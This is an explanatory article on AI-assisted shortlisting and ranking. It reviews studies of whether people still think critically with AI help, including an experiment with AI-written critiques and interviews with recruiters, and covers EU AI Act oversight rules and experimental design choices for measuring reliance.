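# AI-assisted shortlisting and ranking: what between-subjects studies show about critical engagement

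## What is AI-assisted shortlisting, and what would critical engagement with it look like?

Shortlisting means choosing a small set from a larger one, such as a dozen applicants to interview out of three hundred, the papers a conference will accept, or the flats worth a visit. In AI-assisted shortlisting, software does part of this work. It may propose criteria, score the candidates, rank them or recommend which to choose, but a person makes the formal decision. Employers use such systems on job applications, and the same technique works on grant proposals or almost any list that fits in a spreadsheet. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, have begun to ask whether the person making the decision still thinks about it.

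### Shortlisting, ranking and screening

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, break shortlisting into steps. The selector chooses criteria, weights them, applies them to the candidates, and sorts the results. People also revise their criteria as they learn more about the candidates.

In an invented example, a foundation receives 80 proposals for youth projects, and a programme officer must choose twelve to send to a panel, which will fund five. Choosing the twelve is shortlisting. Places are limited, so letting one proposal in keeps another out, but the order within the twelve makes no difference to the panel. If the panel asks for all 80 in order of merit, the officer is ranking. This requires finer judgments, because she has to decide whether the 40th proposal is better than the 41st even though the answer won't affect which proposals are funded. In one-by-one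 screening, she passes or fails each proposal against a fixed standard (is the applicant a registered charity, is the budget below €50,000, is the plan workable) without looking at the others, so the number that pass is not set in advance.

In practice the tasks are often combined. The officer may screen out 25 ineligible proposals, rank the remaining 55 and shortlist the top twelve. But mistakes have different consequences in each task. Swapping the third and fourth proposals is harmless when both go to the panel anyway, but swapping the twelfth and thirteenth ends one applicant's chances. Wrongly passing a proposal in screening doesn't displace another unless more proposals pass than the panel can read. An experiment on one of these tasks is therefore only indirect evidence about the others.

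### Where the AI comes in

The earliest point of entry is the choice of criteria. In Drosos and colleagues' prototype, the user loads a table of candidates and types in an objective, and the system suggests weighted criteria. For the youth fund it might suggest "local need" and "track record". The weights can decide the outcome even if every score is accurate. Suppose proposal A earns 9 out of 10 for local need and 4 for track record, and proposal B earns 6 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6.5. If need counts for 70 per cent, A wins by 7.5 to 6.6.

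AI can also do the scoring and ordering. The European Commission's examples of recruitment software include tools that compare CVs with job descriptions and produce numerical scores, "top 5" lists or labels such as "high fit". Mistakes at this stage are often more ordinary. For example, a language model might credit a proposal with a partner organisation that appears nowhere in the text, which the officer can catch by opening the proposal.

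Finally, the system may recommend a decision, with or without reasons. A bare "reject" leaves the officer to assess the proposal from scratch or accept the advice without checking it. A reason ("the budget omits staff costs") gives her a claim she can check in a minute. It also draws her attention to the budget and away from whatever the reason leaves out.

### Reliance and critical thinking

Reliance is acting on AI advice, and it is often sensible. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. People also make the opposite mistake. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that people who are overconfident in their own ability may ignore an AI system's suggestions, while others rely on them too heavily. To count either mistake, a researcher needs a ground truth, an independent standard by which a selection is right or wrong.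 Such a standard exists for whether an applicant is a registered charity, but hardly for which twelve youth projects are best, at least on the day of the decision.

This is partly why Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, worry less about factual errors, which they argue developers broadly know how to reduce. They see a more lasting problem in satisficing, the human habit of settling for a good-enough answer, in work that has no single right answer. They cite several studies in which people using AI tools produced more uniform work. If every foundation in a country adopted the same suggested criteria, the same sort of project might win everywhere, even if the scores contained no false statements.

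The remedy they propose is critical thinking, a term with no agreed definition. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) adapts an older one by the philosopher Robert Ennis: reflective thinking about what to believe or do when dealing with AI systems and their output. Drosos and colleagues work with the taxonomy that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his collaborators published in 1956, which sorts the aims of learning into six levels. In the youth fund they might look like this:

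| Level | What the person does | What the programme officer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Recalls facts and ideas | Remembers that the fund does not pay for buildings |
| Comprehension | Shows understanding of them | Explains in her own words what the AI's criterion "community reach" counts |
| Application | Puts them to use | Scores one proposal on "community reach" herself |
| Analysis | Contrasts and relates ideas | Notices that "community reach" and "number of partners" both favour large charities |
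| Synthesis | Combines ideas into something new | Merges the two and adds a criterion for districts that have no youth service |
| Evaluation | Judges by criteria | Decides whether the resulting twelve serve the fund's purpose |

Sarkar and colleagues report that writers often define critical thinking as the last three levels together. The officer still needs the earlier levels, because her analysis of "community reach" is no use if she has misunderstood what the criterion counts. Bloom's group was also describing what students should learn. A decision at work isn't better just because it involved a higher level, and sometimes remembering a rule is the most useful thing an officer can do.

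Sarkar and colleagues cite a deeper objection from the psychologist Daniel Willingham, who denies that critical thinking is a skill people can learn once and apply to any subject, because it depends on practice and knowledge of the subject. If he is right, an officer who thinks critically about youth work may be poor at evaluating AI-scored engineering bids, and an experiment that gives a recruiter's task to people who have never recruited may understate what recruiters can do.

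In shortlisting, critical engagement means examining the AI's criteria, evidence and recommendations before accepting, changing or rejecting them. It depends on metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) divides into monitoring and control. An officer is monitoring when she realises at proposal 60 that she has read only AI summaries since proposal 40, and she exercises control when she goes back and opens the twenty proposals she skipped. Monitoring includes knowing how likely one is to be right, and AI help may be particularly damaging here. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people, especially novices, to check themselves. An officer who struggles through a muddled thirty-page proposal knows from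 the struggle that her grasp of it is shaky, but she gets no such warning when she reads a clean summary instead.

*Designing Against Deskilling* cites a similar effect among students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model. Their performance declined in a later unaided exam, and they did not recognise the decline. Much of this evidence comes from education, and experienced selectors may be better than students at noticing what they have not understood.

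### Why agreement is a poor guide

Counting how often people overrule the AI would be a misleading measure of critical engagement, because people can agree with it after careful checking or overrule it carelessly. Suppose the officer opens the proposal that the AI ranked fifth, checks the budget, compares it with the proposals ranked near it and leaves it in fifth place. She has engaged critically while agreeing with the AI, whereas a colleague who rejects the same proposal because its prose sounds machine-written has not. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* draws on a theory in which people either evaluate content with effort or rely on simple cues such as fluency and apparent expertise. Relying on a cue can lead someone to reject a proposal as easily as to accept it.

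Real selectors do both. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 people in the United States who use generative AI in hiring. One of them treated words in bold type on a résumé as a warning sign that a candidate had used AI. Another, a chief executive, had not wanted to hire a certain applicant because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT put the applicant on its shortlist, the executive judged her take-home assessments to be very good, and she got the job. That is agreement with an independent check behind it. (The executive also praised ChatGPT for not being biased, which a single case cannot establish.)

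The final list alone does not show what people did before they decided, so a researcher has to find out whether they opened the application, what they compared it with, and which criterion they questioned.

### Comparing groups of people

Suppose a researcher finds that officers who work with AI check fewer proposals than officers who avoid it. The AI may have made them careless, or careless officers may be more willing to use it. Random assignment addresses the second possibility because chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups differ in diligence and experience only by luck. In a between-subjects study, each participant works in only one condition, or version of the task, and the researcher compares the groups (in a within-subjects study, everyone works in every condition). Drosos and colleagues ran a between-subjects study in which 24 people shortlisted with AI help, some with and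 some without short AI-written criticisms of the suggested criteria. Because each participant sees only one version, experience with one can't affect how they work in the other. However, the researcher can't learn how the same officer would have behaved in the other condition, and chance differences between groups even out reliably only when the groups are large.

### What recruiters say about their control

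In interviews that Surati and colleagues held between September and December 2025, participants overwhelmingly felt that hiring decisions were their own. One called herself "the deciding factor", and another said his team used no AI for real decisions. But they also described AI systems that drafted job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, filtered applicants and summarised interviews. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and the information before the recruiter reaches what feels like the decision.

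Some recruiters checked very little. One saw no need to double-check which applicants her AI filter removed, because she trusted it. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15 per cent of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control despite checking so little, because she was the one responsible and the agent did only what she told it to do. A director of recruitment described what can go wrong. His team used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it, and nobody noticed that a criterion about seventh on the list did not belong there and was distorting the ranking of candidates. This is a real case of the weighting problem in the youth fund example.

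One participant was less trusting and refused to rely on AI for screening at all. Several had little choice about using AI, because their employers had made it a company goal or because they now received more applications than they could read.

The interviews don't show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their 22 participants, all 22 already used generative AI, and they were recalling their own conduct. No one compared their shortlists with what they would have chosen unaided. But the interviews do give a reason to distrust a selector's feeling of being in charge as evidence of critical engagement, because a selector can feel that way while hardly looking.

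### What European law asks of the overseer

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, lists systems for recruiting or selecting people among the high-risk uses of AI, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even when recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision, whereas a tool that only schedules interviews is exempt. The law firm DLA Piper interprets the Commission's draft guidelines the same way in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The employment category covers the selection of people, so the youth fund's proposals would probably fall outside it.

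For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and the employer that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell candidates that it is using such a system.

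These are conditions for critical engagement, but neither article sets a test of whether a recruiter examined a particular shortlist. The recruiter who moved candidates forward "almost blindly" had the power to override throughout. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

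Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date. A ranking tool already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

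## What did the 24-person experiment on AI critiques find?

All 24 people in the experiment by Drosos and colleagues used the same AI software, which suggested criteria, scored the candidates and ranked them. Half the participants also saw a provocation beside each suggested criterion, a short AI-written text that criticises the suggestion or offers an alternative. Because everyone had AI help, the study can test whether adding provocations makes people more critical, but not whether AI help weakens critical thinking in the first place. The measurements didn't clearly show that provocations made people more critical, but the researchers concluded from what participants said while working that they can have that effect.

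Their manuscript is dated January 2025 and labelled "unpublished working draft". There seems to be no later version. Sarkar's list of his own work, *Publications & related shenanigans*, updated in September 2026, includes a companion paper on the prototype but does not list the experiment.

### From an objective to a ranked list

For a list of charity grants, the user's objective might be "Prioritize children". A language model then suggests criteria, which the researchers call "factors". Sarkar and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the prototype in the companion paper, gave the model the objective and the first 40 rows of the table. They capped the factors at five to avoid overwhelming people.

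Each factor appears on a card with a title, the columns it draws on, a plain-language criterion and an importance rating. One card for the charity grants was titled "Amount of Grant", with the criterion "Higher numerical values" and medium importance. In the provocation condition, the card also had a yellow box with a warning that larger grants may not mean more impact on children and advice to consider a project's efficiency and scope. Users can rewrite the criterion, change its importance, delete the card or add a new one. When they press "Apply", the model determines which rows meet the criterion.

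The same model writes the suggestion and the criticism in a single response. Sarkar and colleagues reproduce the instruction, in which the model is told to give the risk of using each criterion and, even if there is no risk, a case where the opposite criterion would be better. The experiment used a very similar instruction. Every card therefore gets a provocation, however sensible its criterion, so a yellow box is not evidence that the model has found a fault, and users have to judge for themselves whether there is one.

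A row's ranking depends on its score, which is the sum of the weights it earns. A factor of high importance has a weight of 1, medium 0.66 and low 0.33. A row earns a factor's full weight if the model judges that it meets the criterion, and nothing if it doesn't.

This example uses three cards from the actual task and two invented charities. "Target Population Mention" (high) checks for words such as "children" and "young people", "Amount of Grant" (medium) favours larger sums, and "Specificity of Proposal" (medium) favours detailed descriptions. Riverside requests £2,000 for "activities for young people" and gives no details. Northfield requests £20,000 to refit a school kitchen and itemises the work, but its application contains none of the words on the first card.

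| Settings | Riverside | Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| As the AI suggested them | 1 | 0.66 + 0.66 = 1.32 |
| After lowering "Amount of Grant" to low | 1 | 0.33 + 0.66 = 0.99 |
| After also adding "school" to the keywords | 1 | 1 + 0.33 + 0.66 = 1.99 |

With the AI's own settings, Northfield comes first because two medium factors together outweigh one high factor, even though the objective is to prioritise children and only Riverside mentions them. Both edits in the table respond to provocations that participants saw, and they move the ranking in opposite directions. Drosos and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring method, which they chose because it was easy to build, is essentially arbitrary. It doesn't favour either group, since both used it. But one small edit can reorder a list, so an unusual shortlist doesn't prove that a participant thought deeply.

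### Twelve people in each group

The researchers recruited participants by emailing spreadsheet users who had expressed interest in their institution's studies, and paid each participant $50. The 24 participants came from four continents; 22 had a lot of experience with spreadsheets and 15 used generative AI regularly. The researchers balanced the two groups of 12 for experience with spreadsheets and AI. They don't mention assigning participants at random, so the groups may have differed systematically in other ways.

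After a tutorial, each person completed one task in a 90-minute remote session. In each condition, six people shortlisted charities and six shortlisted films. The charity task used grant applications from the area around Cambridge, England, each with a title, a description and the amount requested. The film task used a table of Netflix titles and the objective "Family movie night of bad movies". Drosos and colleagues wanted one serious task in an unfamiliar field and one casual task in a familiar one.

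Participants thought aloud as they went through the cards, kept going until they were satisfied with the list, and then explained it to the researcher. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires and gave an interview. The researchers stressed that there was no correct solution. This suits the task, but with no correct answer to compare the shortlists against, we can't tell from the study whether provocations improved them.

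Everyone who did the same task started with the same cards, which the researchers had generated in advance. After that, the system ran live, and its output depended on each person's edits.

A flaw in the charity task may have made the groups look more alike than they should. Two of the task's five cards, on geographical reach and past performance, required data that the table did not contain. Several participants treated these unusable suggestions as provocations. The group without yellow boxes saw the same two cards, so its members may have received a weak form of the treatment.

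### Hardly any measurable difference

None of the main comparisons was statistically significant, which means that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences of this size.

| Measure | With provocations | Without provocations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity shortlists (median; 1 = identical) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film shortlists (median; 1 = identical) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
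| Actions in the interface (group total) | 155 | 152 |
| Reflection, adapted questionnaire (median, out of 5) | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Reflection, new questionnaire on AI work (median, out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system (median, out of 7) | 5.29 | 5.04 |

The most encouraging result for provocations is that, in both tasks, people who saw them produced shortlists that were less alike. This would help address the worry that AI users all end up with the same choices. However, each median comes from the lists of only six people. Some of the variety may also come from the model, because Sarkar and colleagues could not make its answers fully repeatable. That applies to both groups, but with so few people it might not have affected them equally.

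Participants took about 13 actions per person in each condition, and those with provocations did not edit, apply or add factors noticeably more than the others. They talked somewhat more, making more remarks in every category except comments on a factor's importance, but these differences were not significant either. One of the categories was mentioning a provocation, which only participants with provocations could do.

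The group with provocations scored lower on both reflection questionnaires, even though provocations are meant to encourage reflection. It would be a mistake to make much of this result.

The first questionnaire, adapted from one for students, includes statements about general habits ("I often reflect on my actions") that an hour with AI critiques is unlikely to change. The score averages all 16 answers, but some of the statements describe not having to think, and Drosos and colleagues do not mention reversing those answers first. People in pilot sessions struggled to relate the questions to the prototype, so the researchers wrote the second questionnaire themselves.

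Four questionnaire items did differ significantly. Two were about whether the task required an understanding of the data and its subject. People with provocations agreed less strongly, with medians of 4 against 5 on both items (p = 0.023 and p = 0.045, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if provocations had no effect). Drosos and colleagues suggest that provocations support people in unfamiliar fields, but that people may also be tempted to rely on that support. On the trust questionnaire, people with provocations agreed more that "the system provides security", with medians of 5 against 3 out of 7 (p = 0.003).

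The result for the fourth item, "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong," is the hardest to reconcile with the idea behind provocations. The mean was 3.08 with provocations and 4.08 without, and the medians were 3.5 and 4 (p = 0.039). Participants who were shown a written criticism of every initial suggestion were less inclined to say they had doubted the suggestions.

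Drosos and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest that participants may have relied too much on the provocations. Someone who is given ready-made objections may feel that the checking is already done. A more innocent explanation is that the provocations changed what participants understood by "wrong". A preference for larger grants can have limitations without being false, so someone who had spent the session weighing such limitations might honestly report that they had hardly thought about error. Neighbouring items, which asked whether participants had checked the suggestions for errors or weaknesses and whether they had been sceptical, showed no significant difference. With 42 items across the three questionnaires, a few would probably differ by chance.

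The 12 people who saw provocations generally agreed, when asked to rate them, that they were relevant, influenced their decisions and helped them think critically. Only participants 15 and 19 disagreed that provocations had influenced them, and they were also the only two in the group who had just "casually tried" generative AI. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the reflection scores, but the raters had never used the tool without provocations, so they could only guess what difference the provocations made.

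Drosos and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of significant results. The sample was too small to reliably detect any but very large differences, the questionnaires were hard to interpret, and moments of conscious critical thinking are fairly rare. They add that people differ in how critically they think to begin with, which can obscure the effect of a few sentences on a screen. These explanations are plausible, but the same problems could hide a harmful effect as easily as a helpful one.

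### What participants said as they worked

The researchers' case for provocations therefore depends on the recordings and interviews. They sorted what participants said by the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, with metacognition as a separate category. Because they were invested in improving critical thinking and might favour provocations, they looked for opposing interpretations of their claims and discarded many of their initial themes.

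Participant 17 at first saw one provocation as "just a warning" that gave no tip on how to change the criterion. Later, while thinking about how the criterion would apply to particular rows, the participant found that the provocation had helped to "counter biases", namely an assumption that a grant's impact rises in proportion to its size. This is an example of metacognition because the participant noticed a fault in their own reasoning as well as in the AI's criterion. The participant was less impressed by a warning that the keywords might exclude grants that help children indirectly, and compared it to a card that a player can play but that may have no effect on the game.

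Two people in the film task responded differently to the same text. The AI had suggested choosing films with low scores on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews, and the provocation was that critics and audiences may disagree. Participant 23 began to wonder how many people had given the scores and lowered the importance of the scores as a factor. Participant 7 also revised their importance, but reasoned that critics "would know rather more about the film business". The provocation drew both participants' attention to where the scores came from, and each made a judgment about that instead of simply obeying the text.

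Other participants considered things that were not on their cards. A provocation led participant 21 to think about missing factors and add one to narrow the list. Participant 9 considered which extra columns of data would be useful. The researchers classify such responses as synthesis and analysis. They conclude that provocations prompted thinking at all levels of Bloom's taxonomy, although they report no examples for its lowest level, the recall of facts.

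All the reported examples come from the group that saw provocations. Drosos and colleagues say they chose only examples of a kind that occurred exclusively in that group. But they print no remarks from the other group and don't count critical episodes in either, so readers can't check this contrast. Some of it also follows from the design, because the other group had no provocations to respond to. The useful comparison would be with someone who questioned the Rotten Tomatoes scores unprompted.

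One category in the tally of remarks comes close to this, covering remarks about whether a factor is appropriate or how to improve it. The provocation group made more of these, but not significantly so. The episodes are decent evidence that a provocation can prompt critical thinking in some people, since several participants described the change in their own reasoning. They don't show how often this happens, or how many of these people would have had the same doubts unaided.

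### When a provocation gives people something to do

Drosos and colleagues used the remarks and interviews to derive five dimensions that affect how people respond to provocations: task urgency, task importance, user expertise, provocation actionability and user responsibility. Participants expected to pay less attention to provocations when rushed and more when the stakes were high. Those who knew a field well found less that was new in the provocations.

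Actionability is how clearly a provocation points to a next step. The provocation on "Target Population Mention" recommended adding words such as "school" and "playground", which the user could type directly into the card. The one on past performance warned that the table had no such data and that collecting it might take considerable research, which the user would have to do outside the tool. The one on "Specificity of Proposal" noted that what counts as detailed is subjective, but suggested no next step. The researchers distinguish six kinds of actionability. The last kind suggests no action, even indirectly, but makes people aware that they don't know how to proceed.

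Participant 15 tended to ignore provocations without a clear next step because they were "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it". Some provocations gave people good reason to ignore them. For example, the one on family-friendly genres advised checking each film's age rating, which already had its own card. If many provocations are like that, people will learn to skip them all, as they do with cookie notices.

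Even provocations that were hard to act on sometimes changed how participants weighed the criteria. Participant 11 initially thought box-office performance was important and judged the provocation about it "not useful", but found it confusing enough to start giving box office less weight and other factors more. Drosos and colleagues call this "productive confusion". It is uncertain exactly what the participant read, because the box-office card in the paper's appendix repeats the text of the charity card on past performance, apparently by mistake. The provocation group was divided on whether provocations should be actionable.

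There is a case for leaving some provocations vague. A user who reads the advice to add "school" and types "school" has accepted a second piece of AI advice, though her edit looks like critical engagement. It is critical engagement only if she has considered what the new word will let in, such as an application to repaint a school's staff room. People can't comply in this way with a provocation that offers nothing to copy, although they can still ignore it.

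Participants also wanted to be free to disagree with the provocations. Participant 19 liked that they used the word "may" and suggested things to consider "without saying 'you must do this'". The researchers compare this to asking a colleague for comments without promising to follow them. They call this quality provisionality and treat it as the counterpart of actionability.

### Who feels responsible for the thinking

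User responsibility is how accountable people feel for a decision they make with AI help. Participant 9 said that provocations let them think less about how to structure the data. But during the session, a provocation that suggested an extra column led the participant to consider whether the column was suitable, which is a question about how to structure the data. The researchers hypothesize that participant 9 felt less responsible for spotting gaps and exceptions, and experienced this as thinking less. If so, people's reports of how hard they thought may partly reflect how responsible they felt, which would be another problem for the questionnaires.

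Participants also felt responsible at different stages. Participant 7 would have found it hard not to go back over the entire list at the end, in case they had missed something "because of something the AI didn't ask me". They also worried that charities might lose out because their descriptions lacked certain keywords, and wanted to discuss the factors with other people. Participant 17 thought an imperfect AI shortlist might be acceptable if a group of people made the final decision. That is reasonable if the group can also see the rejected charities, but a group that sees only the shortlist can't reconsider the ones that were dropped.

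Taking responsibility for everything was tiring. Participant 23 lost track of earlier decisions while considering each factor and provocation, and feared that they "did not weigh the factors against each other well". The participant suggested showing only the most important factors. This would reduce the reading, but the AI assigns the initial importance ratings, so its ratings would also determine which of its own suggestions receive scrutiny. Drosos and colleagues describe a tension between wanting to think and wanting not to, and people use these tools partly to save effort.

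The researchers argue that even when the shortlist is good, it matters whether the person or the software did the critical thinking. They hold that the most important product of knowledge work is the change in the worker's own understanding, and that tools should help people build a lasting skill. A charity that has applied for a grant would probably care more about the shortlist than about the selector's understanding. But the selector's thinking also matters to the charity if the AI's criticisms leave out the objection that would have saved its application, because then only the selector can raise it.

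## What does each kind of comparison show?

To find out whether AI makes people think less critically, researchers need a comparison group that works without it. Drosos and colleagues had no such group, which is why the later evidence on professional recruiters matters. Other questions need other comparison groups, and it is easy to confuse their answers.

### Four ways to do the same task

Suppose the youth fund wants to test an AI tool that checks whether proposals meet its eligibility rules. An auditor has already worked out the right answer for 100 old proposals, so there is a ground truth. The fund could have its officers decide alone, let the AI decide alone, give officers the AI's recommendations, or add an intervention, such as a written critique of each recommendation. These are invented results:

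| Condition | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70 |
| AI alone | 85 |
| Officers with AI | 80 |
| Officers with AI and critiques | 82 |

The company that sells the tool can truthfully say that it helps people, because officers get 80 right with it and 70 without it. The fund's treasurer, who accepts the same numbers but is answering a different question, can also truthfully say that people make the AI worse, because it gets 85 right on its own.

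| Comparison | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with AI against officers alone | Does AI help people? | Yes, by 10 points |
| Officers with AI against AI alone | Do people improve on the AI? | No, they cost it 5 points |
| AI alone against officers alone | Which is better unaided? | The AI, by 15 points |
| AI and critiques against AI without critiques | Do critiques help people who already have AI? | Yes, by 2 points |
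| AI and critiques against AI alone | Do people with critiques improve on the AI? | No, they are still 3 points short |

Real experiments produce the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The researchers who ran it also had people identify birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was also right 73 per cent of the time. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI.

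None of these comparisons measures critical engagement. An officer who accepts all 100 recommendations without reading them gets 85 right and outscores colleagues who check. The officers with AI could reach their 80 correct decisions by accepting 76 of the AI's 85 correct recommendations and catching 4 of its 15 mistakes, or by accepting 80 of the correct ones and catching no mistakes.

Drosos and colleagues considered giving every participant provocations, which would have let them watch more people respond. They kept a comparison group for two reasons. First, provocations had worked with students, but people at work may have less patience for extra reading. Second, participants can be mistaken about why they feel something. If one participant says the provocations made her distrust the AI, but people who never saw a provocation report the same distrust, she may have picked the wrong cause.

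### When nobody sees what the rejected would have done

In a laboratory, the AI-alone condition is easy to run because the researcher only has to apply the system to the same cases. It is harder in real selection because an employer learns how the people it hired perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which reports a trial at a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decides whether to release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail. An algorithm produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset. When the judge requires cash bail, nobody observes what that person would have done if released on a signature.

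Random assignment partly solves the problem. The cases with and without a visible recommendation should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If fewer such people are among those released in one set of cases, more of them must be among those given bail, although nobody can identify them. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the judge with and without the algorithm, but not either rate by itself. They can calculate only a range of possible differences for the algorithm alone, which decided no cases.

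The judge disagreed with the algorithm in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25 per cent after seeing it. The recommendations therefore had some influence, but they did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Counting only how often the judge followed the algorithm would have shown the influence but not the lack of improvement in accuracy. A study of hiring could use the same method if the employer's software scored every applicant but showed recruiters the scores of only a randomly chosen group, and if the employer could later judge the performance of those it hired.

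### Separate groups, or the same people twice

Once researchers have chosen the conditions, they have to choose a between-subjects or a within-subjects design. Using the same people twice saves a lot of participants, because a careful person is careful in both conditions and the difference between careful and careless people largely drops out. Lakens (2016) gives the formula for two conditions:

people needed (within-subjects) = people needed (between-subjects) × (1 − correlation) ÷ 2

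The correlation measures how closely people's results in one condition track their results in the other. If it is zero, 64 people tested in both conditions give as precise an answer as 128 people in separate groups, because each person supplies two results. If it is 0.5, 32 people are enough. At that correlation, 24 people who shortlisted both with and without provocations would have given as precise an answer as 96 people in separate groups. *Out of the Loop Again*, a 2025 study of automated nuclear systems, cites a direct comparison from survey research in which within-subjects designs had standard errors 20 to 58 per cent smaller than between-subjects designs.

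Drosos and colleagues gave up this advantage because of carry-over, the effect of the first condition on behaviour in the second. They expected provocations to make people more critical, and that change might last after the provocations disappeared. The second task would then not show how people behave without provocations.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out how much damage this does when half the participants start in each condition and the researcher averages the results of both tasks:

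average estimate = true effect + carry-over gap ÷ 2

The carry-over gap is the average carry-over among people who start without the treatment, minus the average carry-over among people who start with it. Suppose people question three criteria without provocations and five with them, so the true effect is 2. People who start without provocations question three criteria and then five, with no carry-over. People who start with provocations question five, then four instead of three once the provocations are removed, because they keep some of the habit. The gap is 0 − 1 = −1, and the study reports an effect of 1.5. Carry-over cancels out if it is equally large in both orders, but there is little reason to expect that here, because the hypothesis is that provocations change how people think and their absence does not.

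Averaging the two tasks only if a test finds no carry-over is unreliable unless the study is large. Liu and Zhang show that under mild conditions this test has less statistical power than a plain comparison of the first tasks, so a study large enough to trust the test is large enough to do without the second task. In one demonstration, they altered data from a real survey experiment to create a carry-over gap, and the test did not detect it. They nevertheless favour within-subjects designs, provided that researchers argue from the subject matter that carry-over is equal and report how large a gap would overturn their conclusion.

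Another option is to have everyone work without the treatment first. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a negotiation study with 32 people, all participants used a basic interface before one with decision support. The researchers argue that a fixed order was more rigorous for their question than a varied one. A fixed order keeps the new tool from influencing the basic condition, but it can't separate the tool's effect from those of practice and fatigue, which may make people negotiate better or worse the second time. Drosos and colleagues rejected a fixed order for this reason.

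Seeing both versions may also help participants guess what the researchers hope to find. *Out of the Loop Again* plays down this risk and cites an experiment in which telling survey respondents more about the hypotheses had little effect on the results. But a yellow box of criticism that appears halfway through a 90-minute session makes the hypothesis easier to guess than a reworded survey question does.

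Separate groups were a sensible choice for studying provocations, but Drosos and colleagues could have added a within-subjects comparison. As Liu and Zhang point out, the first task of a within-subjects study is a valid between-subjects experiment by itself. If participants had gone on to a second task in the other condition, the researchers could have kept the clean comparison from the first task and used the second to see whether the critical habit lasted. The session would have been much longer than the original 90 minutes.

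### How the effect of AI changes with use

A selector who uses an AI tool every day for a year may treat it very differently from a participant who meets it once. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that separate the first encounter from what comes later. Each one compares the average outcome of the same decision, say an officer's fiftieth proposal, under two different histories:

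- global effect = (AI every time, including now) − (never AI)
- immediate effect = (AI for the first time now) − (never AI)
- habituation effect = (AI every time, including now) − (AI for the first time now)
- skilling effect = (AI every time until now, but not now) − (never AI)

When the immediate and habituation effects are added, "AI for the first time now" cancels out, so their sum is the global effect. With invented figures for the fiftieth proposal:

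| First 49 proposals | Fiftieth proposal | Officers who decide correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70% |
| Without AI | With AI | 76% |
| With AI | With AI | 72% |
| With AI | Without AI | 67% |

The immediate effect is 76 − 70 = 6 points. The habituation effect is 72 − 76 = −4 points, so the global effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points. An experiment on people who have just received the tool would measure the 6-point immediate effect, but the fund would gain 2 points once its officers were used to the tool. The skilling effect is 67 − 70 = −3 points, so officers who lose the tool after 49 proposals do worse than officers who never had it.

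If the fund measured only the global effect, it would conclude that the tool is barely worth having. The breakdown shows that the tool helps at first but that something goes wrong later. Wang and Baiocchi suggest two explanations. Officers may have come to agree with whatever the AI recommends, or they may have become so annoyed with it that they ignore good advice. Both explanations fit the four numbers, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. In either case, the fund could retrain its officers or show them recommendations only where the advice is likely to help. The opposite pattern, a loss at first and a gain with use, would suggest that officers need practice before they use the tool on real applicants.

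The global effect can fall because people gain experience with the task, as well as because they get used to the AI. For example, the tool might add 9 points on an officer's first proposal, because new officers know little about grants, but only 6 on the fiftieth if the officer handled the first 49 unaided. If the global effect on the fiftieth proposal were 2 points, 3 points of the 7-point fall would be due to growing experience and 4 to habituation.

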